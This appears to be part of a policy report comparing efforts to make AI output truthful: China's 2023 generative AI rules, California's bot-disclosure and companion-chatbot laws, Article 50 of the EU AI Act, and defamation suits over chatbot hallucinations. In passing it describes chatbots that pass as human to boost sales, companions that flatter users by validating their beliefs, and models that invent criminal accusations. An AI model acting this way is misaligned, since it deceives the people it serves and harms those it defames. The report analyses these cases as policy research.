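China's leaders had strong reasons to want the country's AI companies to grow quickly. The economy grew by only 3.1 per cent in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 per cent in June 2023. The success of ChatGPT had also convinced them that China was behind the United States, which had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In the DigiChina forum, Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, predicted that the draft's data clause would leave Chinese developers struggling to assemble datasets large enough to keep up with foreign rivals, although it might also push them to build better filters. A strict truth rule would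 thus have slowed the companies that the government was counting on to catch up.

The official question-and-answer document about the measures, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, mentions this aim openly. It cites an instruction from a Communist Party Politburo meeting to take the development of general AI seriously and foster innovation while guarding against risks. The final text also adds articles that encourage innovation. The National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, is second among the agencies that signed it, after the CAC. According to the Carnegie paper, the order of signatures is one measure of a Chinese agency's influence.

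MERICS, a German research institute on China, concluded that the CAC "had to back down" because its usual priority, security, conflicted with the country's economic and geopolitical ambitions. This is a reasonable inference from the outcome. The critics' main contribution was probably to supply technical reasons for a change that other parts of the government already favoured. Zhang Linghan, a prominent legal scholar, expressed the prevailing view in the title of an article on the final rules, which the Carnegie paper translates as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security".

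### Accuracy and core socialist values

The draft's truth requirement came three items after a requirement that AI output reflect the "Socialist Core Values", the Communist Party's official list of principles. The two can conflict. A chatbot that accurately described how the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing while clearing Tiananmen Square in 1989 would have met the truth requirement but almost certainly violated the values requirement.

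The chatbot could still have obeyed both clauses by refusing to answer, as long as the state accepted silence on forbidden subjects. The rule that Evans and colleagues proposed also permits silence, so a system could pass their test while hiding everything that embarrassed the government. But if a chatbot readily answers questions about every other year in Chinese history, a user may guess why it will not discuss 1989. The government would then have reason to prefer a bland or false answer to an honest refusal, and the two duties would become incompatible.

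The final text relaxed the demand for accuracy but kept the political limits. It added content that harms "the nation's image" to the list of things a system must not generate, and extended the list to AI users as well as providers. The text makes no exception for true statements, which can also harm a country's image. Teng (2023) reported that the government had diluted the rules to stay in the AI race while keeping firm control of online content.

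The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* describes the revision as a shift of control from training data to output, but the shift was smaller than that suggests because the draft had already applied the values requirement to output. The softer data clause did make it easier to train models on foreign sources such as Wikipedia, which contain information that China censors. A Chinese model may therefore learn facts that its developer must train it not to state. In Evans and colleagues' terms, such a model could remain honest if it omitted those facts, but not if it asserted the official version after learning that it was false.

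Paul Triolo, another member of the DigiChina forum, called the developers' task "the political alignment problem". Censors had long relied on lists of forbidden words, which do not work well on a system that writes a new answer to each question. He expected companies to use training with human feedback and to build guardrails around sensitive topics, but warned that heavy guardrails would make the answers predictable and dull. Chinese developers thus faced a commercial problem like the one that abstention causes elsewhere, but they could not reduce it by giving the model more information.

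The Chinese government had no need to oppose the standard or attack its judge, as Evans and colleagues had expected of powerful people who fear unwelcome truths. It wrote the standard and would have judged compliance itself. It could keep the truth requirement for mistakes about medicine or train times and use the values requirement against a correct answer about 1989. It could also label an unwelcome truth "false information", and a company would have had little chance of proving otherwise. This is the capture that critics of truthfulness standards fear, and here it was part of the design from the beginning. (In the United States the same fear concerns what a future administration might do with such a rule.)

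### Enforcement since 2023

By 4 September 2023, less than three weeks after the measures took effect, eleven companies had reportedly completed their filings and received permission to offer their services to the public. The CAC registered 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. Few of these could have passed if the regulator had required their output to always be true.

TC260, a technical committee linked to the CAC, turned the general duties into more detailed requirements. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes the resulting document as the first national standard to set specific security requirements for generative AI. The standard covers training data, the model and the assessment companies must complete. The Carnegie paper found the committee's standards "still highly burdensome" but clearer than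 what came before. Companies may value that clarity more than leniency, because a demanding checklist is easier to plan around than a requirement that output be "true".

The CAC's own specialised teams also tested models, concentrating on whether they gave a high rate of appropriate responses to politically sensitive questions. "Appropriate" is a different standard from "true", since a refusal or a recited official position might well have passed, while an accurate account of Tiananmen presumably would not. To measure how far these controls make Chinese models state falsehoods, an outside tester would have to count refusals separately from false answers, as AA-Omniscience does for less sensitive facts.

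The Future of Free Speech, a group based outside China, examined how AI laws and company practices affect expression in China and five other jurisdictions in *That Violates My Policies* (2025). Its earlier work had found that vague rules often led to undue restrictions on speech and access to information, though some models had become more open by April 2025. The Carnegie paper suggests that China's government might tolerate an occasional slip because a chatbot answers one person, whereas a social media post can reach millions.

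Later rules have dealt more with labels and general oversight than with accuracy. Since September 2025, providers have had to mark AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* reports that a new article of national law directs the state to support AI innovation while strengthening ethical governance and security supervision, but sets no detailed duties for companies. The national legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has not published an official draft of a comprehensive AI law.

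The original demand could return in some form. The Carnegie paper argues that China's government loosens its control of technology when it feels behind and tightens it when it feels strong, and DeepSeek's success in early 2025 restored much of its confidence, although the economy remained weak. Models have also become more accurate, which weakens the case against requiring accurate output. The case against making developers guarantee that their training data is true has hardly changed, because they still need far more text than anyone can check.

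### Objecting without elections

The draft's critics got much of what they asked for within three months, even though China has no competitive national elections and a company there cannot expect a court to strike down a rule for restricting speech, as the judge in *Kohls v. Bonta* did in California. Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024) helps explain how. He found that mid-level officials, academics, journalists and companies had done more than the top leaders to shape China's earlier AI rules. For example, technology companies had persuaded regulators to write about "deep synthesis" instead of the more sinister "deepfakes", and a magazine article about exploited delivery drivers had led to new protections for workers.

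The pattern may be continuing with a later draft rule on AI companions. ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs* translates a commentary on that draft by Chen He, who manages data compliance at a large Chinese securities firm. Chen accepted that such products were risky but thought the obligations were very high, and expected AI companies to object collectively.

Objections about feasibility suit such a system because officials can accept them without admitting that the goal was wrong. They also worked in 2023 because the government wanted its AI companies to grow. The companies would have had a much weaker case against the duty to uphold socialist values, because they could meet it by making their chatbots say less and the government had no wish to give it up.

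## Laws that forbid AI to pass as human

California and the European Union regulate whether an AI system can state or imply that it is human. California passed its first such law in 2018 and a second in 2025, and the EU's rule took effect in August 2026. Regulating a single claim lets lawmakers avoid the objection critics made to China's 2023 draft, that nobody could guarantee the truth of everything an AI system writes.

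It is much easier to judge whether a speaker is a machine than whether its answers are right. The company that runs the system knows, the answer is the same in every conversation, and no new research will change it. A developer can put the fact into the model's standing instructions, so a chatbot that seriously claims to be human has almost always stated a negligent falsehood. A regulator can test for this by opening a chat and asking whether it is human. The risk of capture is also lower, since few political disputes depend on whether a shop's assistant is a person.

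In one respect, though, these laws can go further than the rule Evans and colleagues proposed, which almost never requires a system to speak. A chatbot that never mentions that it is an AI has said nothing false, but many listeners will assume it is human. If a law requires the chatbot to correct them, opponents can also object to being made to say something.

### California's bot law of 2018

Bob Hertzberg, a Democratic state senator from the Los Angeles area, introduced SB 1001 in February 2018, after allegations that Russian accounts had tried to influence the 2016 presidential election. GovTech's *Senators Consider Bot Legislation* quoted his explanation to fellow senators: "tell the truth, are you real or not?"

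According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis (2018), the 14 March version of the bill would have prohibited anyone from using an undisclosed bot to communicate with Californians online, on any subject, with intent to mislead them. Websites with at least 50 million monthly US visitors would also have had to let users report suspected bots, decide within 72 hours whether to label or remove each one, and report regularly to the state's attorney general.

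Eight business groups opposed the bill, including the California Chamber of Commerce, the California Grocers Association and TechNet, a trade association for technology companies. They thought the definition of a bot was too broad. Hertzberg agreed to exempt business bots whose customers had opted in, but his other amendments made the bill harsher for everyone else. They redefined a bot as any online account that was automated or designed to mimic a person's account, which could include a parody account run by hand. They also added a presumption that anyone who used a bot without disclosing it meant to mislead.

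The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, asked Hertzberg to withdraw the bill. In its letter, EFF (2018) defended harmless bots, such as one that tweeted poetry and another that mocked people who will argue with anyone. Some artists want their audience to wonder whether a machine is behind the work, and a label would ruin that effect. EFF also cited constitutional limits on compelled speech.

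EFF's most practical objection to the bill concerned anonymity. The bill made platforms judge whether a reported account was a bot, though they often didn't know who ran it. A platform can guess from mouse movements or keystroke timing, but someone who dictates because of a disability may look like a machine. Many accounts also belong to what EFF called "centaurs", teams of a human and a machine. People who wanted to silence an opponent could report the opponent as a bot, and the platform might then demand proof of identity before restoring the account. Because the platform had only 72 hours to decide, its safest choice would be to delete the account.

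Hertzberg's office worked with EFF on changes to the bill. Capital Public Radio's *Bot Bill Moves Ahead In California Legislature But Not Without Opposition* (2018) reported in June that Hertzberg had narrowed it and removed some of the reporting duties. The law that Governor Jerry Brown signed on 28 September put no duties on platforms. EFF called the result "a crucial victory".

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) applies only when the person using a bot intends to mislead someone about its artificial identity, does so for the purpose of "knowingly deceiving the person about the content of the communication", and is trying to bring about a sale or influence a vote. Suppose a furniture shop's chatbot calls itself Emma, lets customers believe it is a woman in the showroom, and describes every sofa accurately. The shop may not have violated SB 1001,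 because the chatbot deceived customers about who was speaking but arguably not about the content. Cooley's *California Regulates Online Bots* notes that the law does not strictly require disclosure, though a clear disclosure protects the person using the bot from liability under it.

The ban as enacted covers bots on any public website or app, although EFF praised the law as applying only to platforms with at least ten million monthly visitors from the United States. The law defines "online platform" by that number but uses the term only to exempt the platforms' service providers.

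By the end, some opponents of the bill thought it was too weak. On 30 August, the day the Assembly passed it, Consumers Union (2018), the advocacy division of Consumer Reports, asked the legislature to delay it. It argued that most fraudulent accounts were only partly automated, with perhaps one employee running a hundred of them as a full-time job. The law covers an account only if a machine is responsible for "all or substantially all" of its activity, so it would not cover that employee's accounts. EFF had raised the opposite concern, that a broad definition would catch innocent people. The California Legislature's *California AB 410* (2025) proposed keeping the existing ban and adding a separate duty for anyone whose bot communicates autonomously with another person.

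### Companion chatbots in 2025

SB 1001 did little about chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners, since they need not be selling anything or seeking votes. Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 to regulate them, partly because a teenager in Florida had died by suicide after becoming attached to a chatbot. The bill changed a good deal between July and September 2025. The earlier provisions below come from a summary by the California Legislature (2025) and from PYMNTS's *California Advances Bill Regulating AI Companions Amid Concerns Over Mental Health Issues*, and the final ones come from the California Senate Rules Committee (2025).

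| | Summer version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is AI | To every user, before any conversation | To known minors, and to others only if a reasonable person would be misled |
| Reminder every three hours | To every user | To known minors |
| Manipulative ways of keeping users engaged | Operator must take reasonable steps to prevent them | No rule |
| Independent audits | Required, with public results | Not required |

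The final law still requires operators to have a protocol for users who mention suicide and to take reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit images from users they know are minors. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

TechNet had complained that the bill would cover general-purpose systems. Its California director named Google Gemini as an example and called the penalties "overly punitive", according to the Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI online safety bills amid free speech concerns*. The legislature added exemptions, including some for video games and smart speakers.

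As SB 243 grew weaker, it won over some of its opponents and lost some of its supporters. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, reported that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Chamber of Progress, which is funded by companies including Google, Apple and Amazon, came to back the bill after first opposing it. TechNet remained critical, and a coalition of start-ups called the American Innovators Network asked for a veto, arguing that small companies would struggle to cope with lawsuits. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that had also sponsored the 2018 bot bill, withdrew its support, as did California's paediatricians, who feared that parents would now believe their children had protections that the bill did not provide.

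The industry groups preferred SB 243 mainly because the alternative was AB 1064, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have prohibited companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. It would also have restricted companions that put "validation of the user's beliefs" ahead of accuracy. Aodhan Downey of CCIA called such standards subjective and expected a wave of lawsuits. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reported a broader complaint, that the bill would require factually accurate answers and so force companies and regulators to decide what was factual. The provision on validation seems narrower than that, because a chatbot could make an honest mistake without flattering anyone, but it would still have gone well beyond requiring a chatbot to disclose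 that it was a machine.

The objection may not have mattered much to the outcome. In its request for a veto, CCIA (2025) relied instead on vague definitions, teenagers' right to receive information, private lawsuits and cost. It estimated that, in the worst case, the state would lose $2.7 billion to $40 billion a year in revenue. The upper figure is 15 per cent of California's tax revenue and rests on the assumption that a law about children's AI companions would cost the state all the growth it could otherwise expect from AI. In the letter's more modest scenario, AI companies move 2,000 jobs elsewhere and the state loses $44 million a year.

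Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on 13 October 2025. *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that he feared the bill's broad restrictions might amount to a total ban on minors' use of such products, which was close to what the trade groups had argued. He signed SB 243, after his office had helped shape its last amendments.

Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign". In the first half of 2025, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress each reported spending nearly $200,000 on lobbying in California, CCIA reported $60,000 and the American Innovators Network $40,000, for a total of about half a million dollars. Common Sense itself reported more than $94,000. These figures include lobbying on many other bills and exclude the summer, when the lobbying probably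 peaked, so they neither confirm nor refute the multimillion-dollar claim. The American Innovators Network also spent more than $50,000 in three months on digital ads about California politics, and over two dozen of the ads attacked AB 1064.

Bauer-Kahan promised to reintroduce her bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Newsom Faces Pressure Campaign Over AI Chatbots’ Child Safety* (2025). Padilla, who had defended the compromise as the only way to get any protection, introduced SB 1119 in 2026. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described it as one of two companion bills on children's chatbots, with the annual independent audits that were dropped from SB 243.

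### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires disclosure by default. Under Article 50(1), a company that provides a system meant to interact directly with people must design it so that they learn they are dealing with AI. The main exception is for cases where this is obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". California requires a notice to adults only if a reasonable person would be misled, so the EU law covers doubtful cases that California's does not. Article 50(1) applies regardless of intent or whether the system is selling anything, and it would require a notice for the chatbot called Emma.

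The European Commission (2026) published guidelines on 20 July that apply the duty to AI companions, voice assistants and agents that make bookings or negotiate contracts. An agent should disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* explains that the notice must come no later than the first interaction. A badge beside the text box is enough, but calling the system an "assistant" or mentioning AI in the terms and conditions is not.

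Under the guidelines, a company need not give the notice if an employee properly reviews the AI's reply and sends it as the person the customer is talking to. It is not enough that an employee could step in. This test is easier to apply than California's "substantially all", but a seller could still hide its AI by paying people to read and approve the AI's messages.

Other parts of Article 50 require companies to mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect, and to label deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest. The labelling duty is lighter for deepfakes that are evidently satirical, which partly addresses the complaint that Christopher Kohls made against California's label. People who use AI for purely personal purposes do not have to label their deepfakes.

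The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, revised the AI Act to make it simpler for business and came into force on 27 July. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), it postponed the rules for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 but did not change the substance of the transparency duties. Article 50 began to apply on 2 August as planned. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) confirmed that companies with generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks. If any company pressed for chatbots to be allowed to pass as human, it did not succeed. Disclosing that a chatbot is an AI with a sentence or a badge costs far less than the risk management expected of high-risk systems,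 unless the company's income depends on customers not knowing they are talking to one.

### What disclosure costs

Disclosure reduces sales for some sellers. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from chatbots or from skilled employees. Chatbots that did not disclose that they were machines sold as much as the skilled employees and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When chatbots disclosed this before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7 per cent, to slightly below the level of inexperienced employees. Customers were curt with chatbots that disclosed and thought them less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although the chatbots were equally competent in both cases.

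The loss of sales may be smaller now, because the calls predate modern chatbots and customers with more experience of AI reacted less strongly even then. Disclosing later in the call also reduced the loss, but Article 50 rules that out by requiring the notice at the first interaction. SB 1001 doesn't specify when to disclose. More importantly for an honest seller, it applies only where there is deception about content, so such a seller can probably go on using an undisclosed chatbot and keep most of those sales. The spring 2018 version of the bill would have required the seller to disclose or face a presumption that it meant to mislead.

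Political persuaders seem to lose much less from disclosure. For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies, labelled as the work of an AI or of a human expert, or not labelled at all. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95 per cent of those who saw a label believed it, yet the labels made no significant difference to persuasion. Readers can judge a short written argument on its merits, whereas a customer on the telephone is also deciding whether to trust the caller. The result helps explain why campaigns did not lead the opposition to disclosure, and suggests that disclosure alone gives voters little protection. Warning people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them does seem to make it less persuasive.

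Most customers of companion companies know that they have chosen an AI, as did the people who grew attached to GPT-4o, so they learn nothing new from a notice at the start. A reminder every three hours threatens the companies more, because it interrupts the long sessions on which their business may depend and breaks the illusion for adults who want uninterrupted role-play. California's final text spares both the companies and these adults by requiring the reminder only for users known to be minors. No organisation of such adults was among the bill's listed opponents. EFF came closest to speaking for them when it objected to a ban on engagement rewards that would have applied to adults as well as children. The EFF arguments quoted in the Senate's analysis concerned the rewards, the suicide protocol and a compulsory warning that chatbots may not suit some minors, but not the notice that a chatbot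 is AI.

### Enforcement

SB 1001 has been in force since 1 July 2019, but there is little public evidence of enforcement. The law has no enforcement mechanism of its own, as Consumers Union had complained. Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use Of Undeclared Bots* noted that SB 1001 gives individuals no right to sue, though regulators and plaintiffs could try using California's general law against unfair competition. Under that law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. A customer who bought a worthless product from a bot might qualify, but a voter deceived by one would have to rely on a public prosecutor. The customer or prosecutor would also have to prove what the bot's user intended.

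SB 243 is easier to enforce because injured users can sue for a fixed sum, though they may still have to argue that a reasonable person would have been misled. Child-safety groups told Axios that a company can avoid its duties towards minors by not finding out which users are minors. From July 2027 operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish data from the reports.

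The EU has the strongest penalties, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. National authorities and the Commission have been able to enforce Article 50 only since August 2026, and the guidelines that explain it are not binding.

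## Lawsuits over false statements by chatbots

A chatbot can say that it is an AI and still invent a criminal record for a real person. Defamation law already offers a remedy for such falsehoods, and since 2023 several people have sued OpenAI, Meta and Google under it. These lawsuits show how developers respond when a false statement may already be illegal.

In the United States, someone who sues for defamation generally has to prove that the defendant made a false statement of fact that would damage the plaintiff's reputation, communicated it to at least one other person ("publication"), was at fault, and caused harm. A private person usually needs to show only negligence. A public figure has to show "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must show that the people responsible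 for the publication had that state of mind, which is difficult when no employee wrote or read the statement.

Defamation law covers far less than the standard Evans and colleagues proposed. A voter who gets the wrong registration deadline from a chatbot can't sue for defamation, because the error is about the law, not about her. But developers lack one protection that platforms have. In *Can AI Libel You?*, Volokh and Bambauer explain why Section 230, the federal law that helped X Corp. defeat one of California's deepfake laws, does not cover text that a company's own AI generates.

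### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had filed against Washington state's attorney general. After several tries, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Beats The Charge*, Riehl got a summary that falsely described the lawsuit as one against Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights campaigner, for fraud and embezzlement. Walters was a spokesman for the foundation, and Riehl never published the accusation.

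OpenAI failed to have the case dismissed at the start, but on 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial. She had several independent grounds for the ruling, according to Wilson Sonsini (2025), one of the firms that represented OpenAI.

One was that the summary could not defame Walters in the circumstances. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) reports her finding that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken it as fact. According to the order, quoted in MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025), ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" him that it could be inaccurate. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) adds that Walters did not show that Riehl had believed the summary.

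Walters also failed to prove fault. He argued that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could hallucinate. Cason found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular output would probably be false. According to Gibson Dunn, another of OpenAI's law firms, Walters could not prove even negligence and could not recover damages.

The warnings helped OpenAI, but the ruling does not establish that a warning is enough to avoid liability. Riehl was a journalist who shared Walters's cause, had the real lawsuit to compare with the summary, and did nothing with the false claim. OpenAI would have won on fault or damages even without the warnings.

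### Wolf River, Starbuck and Keene

In late 2024, sales staff at Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. Some customers said they had learned from Google searches that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No such lawsuit existed. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reports that the falsehood appeared in the AI summary at the top of the results, and that the search box suggested a settlement when anyone typed the company's name. Wolf River tried and failed to correct the errors with Google's own tools, then sued in March 2025, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. The case does not appear to have reached a verdict. If the court treats Wolf River as a private figure, the company will have to show only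 negligence. Unlike Walters, it can name readers who believed the claim and took their business elsewhere.

Robby Starbuck, an activist against corporate diversity programmes, has sued both Meta and Google. He sued Meta because its AI had falsely linked him to the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. According to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*, Meta settled in August 2025 and hired him to advise it on political bias in its chatbot, while Google has contested his suit. The Meta settlement gave one aggrieved person some say over what a chatbot should treat as biased, whereas people who fear capture usually picture a government controlling the judge of truth.

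Google chose to fight Starbuck's lawsuit, in which he seeks $15 million for 22 statements that he says its AI made between August and October 2025. They include invented accusations of sexual assault, a conviction for violating a restraining order and a guilty plea after a shooting. Google has not argued that any of them is true. On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case (Adams, 2026, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*). At that stage Delaware courts consider only whether the claimant could possibly win, so Starbuck may now demand evidence from Google but must still prove his allegations.

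A federal court in Illinois let part of a similar case proceed in September. James Keene, an author who describes himself as a former FBI operative, alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, falsely said he was serving a life sentence. One overview cited a Wikipedia article that, Keene says, contained no such claim. His amended complaint of 14 October alleges that Google was still publishing false claims about him in late September, long after he had objected, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

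The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2025 that no US court had yet awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot. None of these cases has led to such an award so far, but OpenAI is the only company that has won a ruling on the evidence.

### Warnings and marketing

Google relied on the Walters ruling when it asked Adams to dismiss Starbuck's case. It argued that its warnings would stop any reasonable person from relying on the output. Adams replied that she did not know what the warnings said, how prominent they were or whether the people who read about Starbuck ever saw them. She also noted that Delaware law does not require proof that a reader believed the statement.

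The argument that nobody would rely on a chatbot fits a case like Riehl's, in which an informed reader had the original document. It fits Wolf River's case much less well, because customers who cancel a contract have plainly relied on something. It also conflicts with how companies sell these products. Wachter and colleagues compared several product descriptions with their disclaimers. Microsoft promoted its Bing chatbot as "like having a research assistant" and invited people to "get an actual answer", but elsewhere told them to "double check the facts". Google offered a feature for checking Gemini's replies and warned that this feature could also make mistakes.

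A company can honestly promote a tool that sometimes fails. Someone who asks a chatbot for birthday party ideas loses little if one is bad. But a search summary is meant to save people from reading the sources, so it loses much of its value if it comes with a warning to read them anyway.

In May 2026, a German regional court prohibited Google from repeating most of the claims in AI Overviews that two Munich publishing companies had complained about, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation (LG München I, 2026). The overviews appeared in response to a search for one of the companies' names and the German word for "scam". They contained claims that the companies lured customers into unwanted subscriptions and changed names to avoid detection. Google's AI had linked the companies with unrelated firms, and the first source it cited was a law firm's warning that did not mention them.

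Google argued that its links showed users that the content came from others, and that people know they can't blindly trust AI. The court answered that a publisher remains liable for a headline even if a careful reader could learn the truth by reading on. The overview read as a complete answer and didn't hint that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be far less useful if everyone had to check every link. Google has nevertheless repeated in public that "people can dig deeper and verify", according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

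A more prominent warning might help Google win such cases, but it would make the product less attractive, as declining to answer does. Google would have to decide how many users it was willing to discourage.

The ruling went further than the German autocomplete case of 2013, in which Google had to act only after it learned of a violation. Because the software had composed an answer rather than suggested a search, the Munich court treated the overview as Google's own statement and denied it the protection that search engines have for other people's pages. The court also gave Google's free-speech interest little weight, because the text came from an algorithm and expressed no one's conviction. If other courts agree, developers will find it harder to oppose truthfulness standards in Europe on free-speech grounds.

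German law is not settled, though. Google plans to appeal the Munich ruling, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026). In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) sees courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm moving in the same direction as Munich, and the Hamm case may go to the Federal Court of Justice. But four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search results, reasoning that users understand the results as summaries of other people's websites. In *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the law firm Grünecker thinks this reasoning is closer to how search works and warns that publisher-style liability could make companies remove too much.

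### What the company knew and what the user asked

A company can also argue that none of its staff knew about the falsehood. This is often true the first time a model makes something up, and the argument helped OpenAI against Walters. It is much less convincing after someone has complained. Starbuck says he wrote to Google's legal department twice, on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements in his lawsuit. Adams has not seen the letters, but she accepted that they might show the responsible people knew of the problem and did nothing. She also gave weight to his having complained publicly about an earlier Google chatbot in 2023. A Google employee had tried to help him at that time, but failed and resigned.

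In the Munich case, the publishers' lawyers wrote to Google by post and email on 2 February 2026. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still produced much the same accusations, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm, which showed that better answers were possible. The publishers did not have to prove what Google knew, because German law allows this kind of injunction without fault.

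Correcting one answer doesn't guarantee that the next will be accurate, because a model writes new text each time. The accusations that Starbuck lists changed from week to week. A developer could filter a person's name out of a chatbot's answers, but then the chatbot couldn't give accurate information about that person either.

Making liability depend on knowledge also gives developers a reason not to test their models. A developer that regularly checks its model's statements about real people will find errors, and a claimant can later use those findings to show that the developer knew. Avoiding such checks leaves less to disclose, although a court might consider the developer's ignorance reckless.

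Google also told the court that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to make them hallucinate and had not named anyone who was misled (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*). Starbuck's lawyer called this "equal parts rank falsehood and victim blaming". The defence has some merit in principle. A person who coaxes a chatbot into a false accusation and shows it to nobody has suffered little, and a developer should not have to pay damages for a statement that person deliberately provoked.

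Much of Starbuck's evidence on this point comes from the chatbot. He says it generated statements that it had shown falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 people and that Google had built it with a "deliberate, engineered bias" against political opponents. Google objected that he can't accuse the chatbot of constantly making things up and then rely on those statements. That seems right, since a language model can readily produce an exact figure or a dark motive in answer to a leading question. Adams called the theory "sensational" but would not rule it out before seeing evidence. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, discusses it as a new way to prove actual malice. Google's records of the conversations would be better evidence of what Starbuck typed and who else received the claims.

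In other cases the user did nothing unusual. Wolf River's customers looked up a contractor, and one of the false answers about Keene was a reply to a question about his net worth. The Munich publishers' search did include the word "scam", but Google's autocomplete had suggested it. The court held in any case that the publishers were complaining about the answer, not the question.

### Data accuracy and the withdrawn directive

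European law already contains something close to a truthfulness standard for statements about people. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors. Unlike American defamation law, it applies even if the false statement never reached or persuaded anyone else. It protects only individuals, so the Munich publishers could not use it.

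The Austrian privacy group noyb has filed two complaints about ChatGPT under this rule. The first, in April 2024, concerned a public figure's date of birth. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations*, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the data. The second, in March 2025, was on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian. ChatGPT had described him as a child murderer with a 21-year prison sentence and mixed real details of his life into the story. Holmen said his greatest fear was that a reader might believe the story.

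OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT and that adding web search had since made it more accurate. Web search may reduce errors, but Google's AI Overviews also draw on web pages and still confused the Munich publishers with other firms. Neither complaint appears to have led to a public decision, so it is unclear whether regulators will treat occasional hallucinations as violations. If they did so strictly, a developer that could not correct a false birthday would have to stop its model from giving that person's birthday at all.

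In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a company's fault had caused a system's output. Technology trade groups argued that other EU laws made the directive unnecessary. Consumer groups wanted the new rights, as did Axel Voss, the German conservative who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. It is hard to tell how much the lobbying contributed.

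The EU's revised product liability rules, which the opponents preferred, cover injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not harm to reputation. Anyone a chatbot defames must therefore rely on national law, which varies by country. Developers avoided a common European rule on proving fault. A year later, Google lost a case in Munich under a German rule that doesn't require fault.

### Liability as a reason to oppose a standard, or to accept one

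A developer that expects such lawsuits has reason to oppose a strict truthfulness standard, even one it could meet, because the standard might weaken its defences. Walters could not prove negligence, but a published limit on false statements would give later claimants a benchmark for judging a company's conduct. Certification would require tests, and the results would make it harder for a company to argue that it did not know its chatbot made false statements. A company that advertised a certificate of truthfulness would also struggle to argue in court that no reasonable person would believe its chatbot.

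The risk of lawsuits affects optional standards too. If a developer signs up to one and then falls short, claimants can quote its promise against it, so its lawyers may well advise it to promise nothing and keep the disclaimer.

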